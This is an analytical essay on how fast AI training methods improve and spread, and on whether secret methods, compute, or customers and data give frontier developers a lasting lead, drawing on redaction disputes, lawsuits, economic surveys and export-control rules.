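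The first estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). It is now mainly of historical interest, because it stops before reasoning models and covers only pretraining. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) suggests that overall progress has been faster since then, because developers moved their attention from pretraining loss to reinforcement learning and better data. Progress on loss alone had probably fallen below 3× a year, while overall progress was more like 4.5×. Both figures are guesses, but the one for loss fits the flat part of OpenAI's loss curve. The estimate of about 6× comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which puts the results of many benchmarks on a common scale.

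The two rates from the Mertens study come from the same data. Its 7.5× for shared progress is about 3.5× a year, since the midpoints of the first and last periods are just over a year and a half apart. The 50-fold reduction for the smallest models took about as long, which gives roughly 14× a year. The second rate is higher partly because it tracks the most efficient model at each date rather than the average one, and because it includes Nvidia's shortcut of cutting down a larger model.

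Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a level that some model has already reached. Distillation, synthetic data written by stronger models, and the knowledge that the goal is possible all help. The main difference at the frontier is that a developer has no stronger model to learn from, except its own unreleased ones. Frontier progress is the improvement in the best model that a fixed amount of compute could produce. It is harder to measure because nobody trained a very large model with the methods of 2020 to find out how good it would have been, so researchers have to extrapolate from small models.

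The highest estimate, 16–60× a year, is explicitly about catching up. For each of 12 score levels on Artificial Analysis's index, the analysis found the models that had reached that level with less compute than any before them, and fitted a line through them. The median across levels was 16× a year, and a weighted average was nearly 60×. However, results for individual levels ranged from 2× to almost 30,000×, and some lines were fitted to only two or three models.

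A critic argued that the result depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers were widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model would look efficient next to them. The analyst reran the analysis without both models, and the median stayed at 16× while the average fell to 44×. The critic accepted that the result did not depend on those two models but still considered the method unreliable, which is reasonable given the range of results. Later models may also be better tuned to the benchmarks, and reasoning models use more compute for each answer, which a count of training compute leaves out.

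Their forecasts were similar. The author expected a gain of about 20× over the next year, with a range of 2× to 200×. The critic expected that the capability level DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp reached with 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in September 2025 would need only 3 × 10²³ FLOP a year later, a gain of about 13×. Both therefore thought catching up was much faster than the older figure of 3×, though the critic expected the measured gain to overstate real progress.

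The choice of rate makes a large difference to what a secret method is worth. If a method makes a developer f times as efficient and others improve by a factor of r each year, they need

ln f / ln r

years to make up the difference. A secret worth 3× lasts a year if others improve at 3× a year, seven months at 6×, and five months at 16×. For a rival that only wants to match an existing model, the faster rate is the relevant one. A rival trying to overtake the leader can't rely on it, because the leader's methods are improving as well.

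## Secrecy in practice and the economics of proprietary advantage

Outsiders can learn only a limited amount from statistics, because they never see the secret methods and have to guess at the compute. The companies know much more about what their methods are worth, and outsiders can infer some of this from what the companies withhold and give away.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

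In autumn 2026 Anthropic let METR, a group that measures AI capabilities, study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR interviewed staff and saw internal figures on pretraining, reinforcement learning and compute, scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future one. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times). It thought AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration.

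Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential details because they might help rival developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which depended on the redacted material. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. According to Mowshowitz, they included the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop the research from speeding up further.

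Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic about the redactions. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the full report. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify and called it a trade-off.

On the same day, Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining losses, noting that AI companies rarely share such data. In September, Anthropic had also published measurements of how much of its research is done by AI and how well it oversees its AI agents. The company seems fairly willing to show rivals how fast it is progressing, but much less willing to share its methods.

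The redactions are good evidence that Anthropic values what it removed, but they don't show that its rivals lack it. Anthropic can't see inside OpenAI or Google, so it has to guess what they know. Suppose a fact would cost Anthropic $50 million if a rival learned it, and there is a 10% chance that the rival doesn't already know it. Publishing it then has an expected cost of $5 million, a lot to pay for one more paragraph in a METR report. A cautious company will therefore redact many things that its rivals have already worked out. All three companies could be guarding the same method, which would give none of them an advantage over the other two but would still keep them ahead of everyone else.

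### DeepMind's embargo

Google published the Transformer in 2017, and its competitors built their businesses on it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former scientists, that Google DeepMind had made research harder to publish (summarized in The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025)). "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one researcher: "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now".

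DeepMind's six-month embargo suggests it mainly wanted a head start, at least for the papers it meant to release eventually. Published techniques took a median of seven months to reach another large model, so the embargo could nearly double the wait. Outsiders can't tell how many papers DeepMind never released.

### xAI's lawsuits

In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that former xAI employees had taken confidential information, including source code for its Grok chatbot, to new jobs at OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), she wrote that xAI had pointed to no misconduct by OpenAI, only to eight employees who left xAI for OpenAI at around the same time.

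xAI tried again with a complaint about one engineer, Xuechen Li, who had given a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. It claimed that OpenAI was "lagging" in reinforcement learning and wanted the secrets behind Grok 4, according to The Next Web's *Musk's trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026). On 15 June Lin dismissed this version too, and barred xAI from bringing the claims again. xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take anything, or that he disclosed any secrets in his presentation (The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026)). MLex's *Musk's xAI loses US trade secret case against OpenAI* (2026) quotes the central reasoning. Asking candidates about their previous work is "a routine part of the hiring process", so it doesn't by itself suggest that an employer is after secrets.

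The court ruled only on what xAI had alleged. It did not have to decide whether the methods were valuable or whether OpenAI used them. Their use would have been very hard to establish. In *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, the law firm Beck Reed Riden asks how anyone could prove that a particular stolen file or method had shaped a frontier model. OpenAI says Li never worked for it.

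xAI has done better against Li himself, who denies wrongdoing. Another article from the firm, *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*, notes that a court granted a temporary restraining order after finding that xAI would probably succeed on its claim against him. That case was still open in June. Trade-secret law seems to work better against someone accused of copying files than against a company that hires people who remember how things were done. California also refuses to enforce most agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor, so a good deal of know-how can change employers legally.

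xAI is also fighting a California law that requires developers to disclose what is in their training data. A district court refused to suspend the law, and in July 2026 the state was defending that decision on appeal, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. xAI had already given away the weights of Grok 2.5. So it released a former flagship's architecture voluntarily, but went to court to avoid describing its data.

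### Why DeepSeek and Moonshot publish

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in 2024 that closed source gives only temporary protection when a technology is changing as fast as AI. He thought the lasting advantage was a team with accumulated know-how, and that DeepSeek lost little by publishing, which helped attract good researchers. After Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2 in 2025, one of its engineers said that a closed model would have received far less attention, and that outsiders had adapted K2 to other hardware within a day. The engineer also argued that releasing the weights forced Moonshot to make a better model, because it couldn't hide a weak one behind a polished product.

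These are the companies' own explanations, but they make economic sense for a developer that is behind. If Moonshot finds a method that is 1.3x more efficient and keeps it secret, it still trails a rival with ten times the compute. If it publishes the method, it gains users and recruits, and other developers may improve it, as Zhipu did with Muon. Zhipu's version reached Moonshot and DeepSeek within months. The drawback is that richer rivals can also use the method, on more chips.

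The incentive could change if one of these companies took the lead. Epoch AI describes several companies that have changed their approach to openness. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek-R1, citing DeepSeek as a reason. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg published an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward" in July 2024, but by April 2026 the company reportedly planned to keep its next models closed at first. Alibaba was also moving towards closed releases.

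DeepSeek and Moonshot keep secrets too, including their data mixtures and most of their training environments.

### How manufacturers protect inventions

Economists have asked manufacturing firms how they keep the returns from their research. For a 1987 paper, Levin, Klevorick, Nelson and Winter asked 650 research executives in 130 lines of business to rate each method of protecting those returns from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). Cohen, Nelson and Walsh published a survey in 2000 in which 1,478 research laboratories estimated the share of their innovations that each method had protected effectively.

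| Means of protection | Products, 1987 | Processes, 1987 | Products, 2000 | Processes, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 4.3 | 3.5 | 35% | 23% |
| Secrecy | 3.6 | 4.3 | 51% | 51% |
| Being first | 5.4 | 5.1 | 53% | 38% |
| Moving quickly down the learning curve | 5.1 | 5.0 | – | – |
| Sales and service | 5.6 | 4.6 | 43% | 31% |
| Manufacturing capability | – | – | 46% | 43% |

Levin and colleagues found that secrecy protected processes better than products. A competitor can buy a product and take it apart, but can't easily observe a process inside another company's factory. In the second survey, secrecy was among the most effective ways to protect both, though the two surveys' questions differed too much for an exact comparison.

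A language model is a product and its training recipe is a process. Releasing the weights reveals the architecture, but the methods for data preparation and reinforcement learning stay inside the company. AI developers therefore behave roughly as the surveys would lead one to expect. The surveys also suggest that secrecy is only one source of profit, and in the 1987 survey it was usually a weaker one than being first. But the surveys cover manufacturers in the 1980s and 1990s, and they measure managers' opinions of what works.

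Even when a secret gets out, only some competitors can use it. Cohen and Levinthal made this argument in 1989 and called the ability to use outside knowledge "absorptive capacity" in a later paper. In their model, a firm's total stock of useful knowledge is

z = M + γ(θS + T)

where M is the firm's own research, S is its rivals' research, θ is the share of that research that leaks, and T is knowledge from outside the industry. The factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much of the available knowledge the firm can absorb. It rises with the firm's own research.

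Suppose a developer does 10 units of research and its rivals do 100, half of which leaks. Universities add another 20, so 70 units of outside research are available. The developer ends up with 24 units if it can absorb a fifth of that research (10 + 0.2 × 70), and 66 if it can absorb four fifths. Cutting its own research to rely on copying would reduce both the research it produces and the share of outside research it can absorb.

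Zhipu copied latent attention from a complete public description, but had to change its optimizer before the method worked well. A company with no experience of testing such changes might have given up on the method. The same leak can therefore help one rival within months and be almost useless to another.

### What a head start is worth

Suppose the leader's methods become more efficient by a factor of g each year, and every method reaches a rival t years after the leader first uses it. The rival is then always using the leader's methods of t years ago. After T years the leader's efficiency has grown to g^T and the rival's to g^(T − t), so the leader's edge is

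g^T / g^(T − t) = g^t

T cancels out. The edge stays the same as long as g and t do, although no individual secret lasts longer than t.

With g = 6, close to one recent estimate, and t = 0.5, the edge is √6 ≈ 2.4×. The leader needs about 40% of the rival's compute for the same result. Other values give very different answers:

| Yearly gain g | Leak after 3 months | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
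|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.3× | 1.7× | 3× | 9× |
| 6× | 1.6× | 2.4× | 6× | 36× |
| 16× | 2× | 4× | 16× | 256× |

The 16× row comes from an estimate of how fast developers catch up with existing models, so it probably overstates how fast the leader's own methods improve.

The time it takes methods to leak matters a great deal. At 6× a year, the edge would match a tenfold compute gap once methods took

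ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 1.3 years

or a little over 15 months to leak. The reasoning training behind o1 took about 14 months to go from OpenAI to DeepSeek's R1, counting from when OpenAI had it in some form. If every method stayed secret for that long, the edge would be about 8×. DeepMind's six-month embargo followed by a typical seven-month lag would give t = 13 months and an edge of 7×.

These estimates of a leader's edge over a capable rival are probably high, because the model assumes that the leader keeps every improvement secret and the rival discovers nothing itself. Much of g comes from public research. If only half of the progress on a logarithmic scale is private, the exponent halves, and the edge at g = 6 and t = 0.5 drops from 2.4× to 1.6×.

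Other assumptions understate the edge. A rival that learns a method today may need three months to train a model with it, which raises t from 0.5 to 0.75 and the edge to 3.8×. Some methods never leak completely, because part of the know-how is tacit. The model also assumes that a method is worth the same to everyone, but some inventions help more at larger scale, which favors the developer with the bigger budget.

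### The case that compute decides

Epoch AI makes the best case that the leading developers' advantage comes from compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and OpenAI spent even more. A developer with a tenth of the compute has to make up the difference through efficiency, and an improvement narrows the gap only if it helps poorer developers more than richer ones.

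Smaller developers could gain more by inventing better methods. They have to be efficient because their resources are scarce, and they can take risks that would be reckless in a much larger training run. But testing new methods takes a lot of compute, and richer companies can also pay researchers more. Many of the most important advances, including the modern language model, scaling laws and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google.

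Copying doesn't clearly favour developers with less compute. OpenAI can read DeepSeek's papers, but its own internal papers are closed to DeepSeek, so publication by smaller developers may even help the leaders more. Distillation more clearly helps developers who are behind, and Epoch AI guesses that it shrinks the compute gap severalfold without closing it. Overall, Epoch AI concludes that efficiency probably can't make up for a tenfold compute disadvantage, though it says the evidence is limited.

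The g^t model supports this when methods leak quickly. A leader with ten times the compute and a 2.4× edge in methods has the equivalent of 24 times the compute. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 72% of that lead.

The tenfold gap is in total spending, which covers serving customers and running experiments as well as training. The gap in any single training run could be smaller, especially if most Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Open-weight models have stayed within months of closed ones despite their developers' smaller budgets. A tenfold disadvantage clearly hurts, but so far it has not kept Moonshot or Zhipu from getting close to the frontier.

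### The case that secrets will decide

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that secret methods could be equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much compute. Until about 2022, developers published nearly everything, so open models were quite good. By 2024 most progress was happening inside a few companies that had stopped publishing. Aschenbrenner expected those companies to pull far ahead, as long as nobody stole their methods.

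Aschenbrenner assumed that efficiency improves by half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2×. Under the g^t model, a lab would then need two years of complete secrecy to gain a 10× edge and four years to gain a 100× edge. Aschenbrenner also expected large gains from better ways of using models, which would shorten those times. Even so, the argument depends on secrets lasting much longer than o1's did.

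Aschenbrenner thought AI companies could keep their secrets, because perhaps only dozens of people at a company need the details of any one breakthrough, and the company could vet and monitor them. People in quantitative trading told him that an hour's conversation could wipe out a firm's advantage, yet these firms keep their secrets. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because every rival can see what is now possible from an AI company's product, whereas a trading firm doesn't sell the public access to its strategies.

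In the essay, Aschenbrenner also guessed that American export controls on chips made computing about three times as expensive for Chinese developers, and complained that the AI companies were letting methods worth just as much leak out. Tighter security might slow a company's research by 10%. No company wants to accept that slowdown alone, but he thought the country would be better off if they all did.

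More than two years later, the gap in capability has not widened as the essay predicted. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed frontier when Moonshot released its weights. This doesn't refute Aschenbrenner, who also warned that without better security, key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. The lag would be short if valuable secrets had leaked, but also if few had existed to begin with. DeepSeek's published account of R1 suggests independent work in at least one important case, since it explains how the company could have built the model without stealing anything.

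Claude Mythos is better evidence for Aschenbrenner's view. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump in capability with Mythos Preview, quotes Anthropic as saying, after interviewing the people involved, that it was confident the gains it could identify came from human research. Anthropic called this the most direct evidence it had, but could not support it in public because the details were "research-sensitive". So a secret advance can apparently produce a large jump. On Raschka's index, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Claude Fable 5, the first Fable model, five months after Fable 5's release in June. Moonshot may have reached that level using completely different methods.

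AI-run research may be the strongest reason to expect larger private leads. A company can use its best model internally before anyone else has access to it, and run many more copies than a poorer rival could afford. Epoch AI, which otherwise emphasizes the role of compute, considers this an uncertain factor that could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stays the same. METR has since found signs that it is already happening at Anthropic.

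METR measured progress in capability, not efficiency. If efficiency also began to improve twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, a yearly gain of 6× would become 36×. If methods took six months to leak, the leader's edge would grow from 2.4× to 6×. Keeping methods secret for just under eight months would be worth as much as a tenfold compute gap.

Rivals have AI researchers too, though, and these might work out a competitor's method faster. If the leak time also halved, to three months, the edge would be

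36^0.25 = 6^0.5 ≈ 2.4×

exactly as before. The question is therefore whether AI speeds up invention more than imitation. A company with the best model and the most chips would probably have an advantage in both, but an imitator has an easier job because it knows the method works. There is no good public measurement of the second effect.

### The case that neither advantage lasts

A group at MIT has argued that even a growing compute gap may stop mattering. In a 2025 paper, Gundlach and colleagues compared a frontier developer that keeps increasing its spending with a "meek" one on a fixed budget. Both benefit from better algorithms and cheaper hardware. Leaving out the loss that no model can avoid, the gap between them is

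ΔL = A(aᵗC₀)^−α − A(bᵗC₀)^−α

where C₀ is their initial compute, a is the yearly growth from shared progress, and b is the faster growth of the frontier developer.

For example, let algorithms improve by 3× a year and hardware by a third, so a = 4. If the frontier developer also triples its spending each year, b = 12. With α ≈ 0.154 and a starting loss of 1, the results are:

| Years | Meek model's loss | Frontier model's loss | Gap in loss | Ratio of losses |
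|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 5.4 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.01 | 30 |

The gap peaks after about three and a half years and then shrinks, although by year 10 the frontier developer is spending 59,000 times as much. Both models are approaching the same limit, so extra spending eventually buys very little.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a later paper co-written by three members of that group, limits the argument. It proves that the gap closes on any measure with an upper bound, such as a test scored out of 100. On an unbounded measure, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than log(log C), subject to a technical condition. Many useful measures grow faster than that.

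The last column of the table shows how this changes the answer. When the error rate on a fixed kind of task is small, it is roughly proportional to the loss, so by year 10 the meek model makes about five times as many errors as the frontier one, and the ratio keeps growing. Either model will eventually satisfy someone who wants a fixed job done almost perfectly, but someone who wants a model to work alone on longer and longer tasks will keep noticing the difference. Fogelson and colleagues expect cheap models to take over some fields and the most expensive ones to dominate in others.

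Secrecy affects this argument through a, because the meek developer needs access to better algorithms. If it never got them and only hardware improved, its loss after ten years would be 0.64 instead of 0.12. If methods leaked after a fixed delay, its disadvantage from secrecy would stay constant. With the same α, a 2.4× edge would give the leader about 13% fewer errors, compared with 30% fewer for a tenfold compute advantage.

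The argument applies to the long run and is little help in predicting who will be ahead in 2027. In the example, the gap in loss is still growing in the third year, and no company can triple its spending for 20 years. The argument works best for mature uses such as translation or routine coding, where a model can become good enough.

### Data, users and revenue

A company can use a temporary lead to gain a more lasting advantage. David Teece's 1986 account, now the standard one, is that when an invention is easy to copy, the profits often go to whoever has the factories, distribution or service needed to sell it. The British company EMI invented the CT scanner but left the business within about a decade, while General Electric, which already sold equipment to hospitals, became a market leader.

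For an AI company, the equivalent assets are customers, data and chips. If a secret method gives a developer the best coding agent for six months, it may win customers who stay after rivals have learned the method. Revenue from those customers pays for chips, which can run experiments that lead to the next method. The customers also supply training tasks for the next agent. Copying the method does not give a competitor these customers, data or chips.

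These advantages have limits too. A business that reaches several models through the same software can switch easily, so it may leave as soon as a cheaper model is good enough. Usage data can become less useful as models move on to harder work, and contracts and privacy promises can keep a developer from training on it. The leader also has to pay for the research that others copy. Epoch AI calls research costs the main reason AI companies weren't yet profitable in early 2026, so a follower can save a lot by spending less on failed ideas.

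A developer that stays several months behind the frontier can also make money by offering a good combination of price and quality. This is part of the reason Chinese models are popular on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many developers' models.

A capable rival can probably acquire techniques more easily than compute, customers or a continuing supply of good tasks, which take longer to build up. A secret method is most valuable to a company with the chips and customers to exploit it quickly, which is one reason the same discovery might be worth hiding at Anthropic and publishing at Moonshot.

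### What governments can control

Governments have tried to slow the spread of AI by controlling exports of chips and technology. America's Export Administration Regulations generally do not cover published technology and software, which anyone can obtain freely. A paper or model file on a public website usually counts as published, so a Chinese engineer can read Nvidia's description of latent experts without anyone needing an export licence. But if unpublished technology is subject to a control, even explaining it to a foreign employee inside the United States can count as an export.

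In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that applied the same distinction to weights. It would have controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but not published weights. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, so each strong open release would have reduced what the government could control. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would have been below its compute limit anyway.

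China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access to them through a website or programming interface.

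These exemptions are sensible, because a government can't take back a paper that thousands of people have downloaded. Under them, export rules can do almost nothing about most of the architectures and algorithms in current open-weight models. The rules could still cover unpublished data recipes, training environments and weights, but enforcement would be difficult when the knowledge is in people's heads. Chips are easier to control, since a developer needs large numbers of them and can't download them.

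Governments have more influence over a technique before it is published. China's draft would simplify licensing for open-source exports but still require permission. Little would change for DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu if officials granted licences freely. But those three companies have written much of the recent open literature on very large models, so the supply of new public methods could shrink quickly if officials began to refuse licences.
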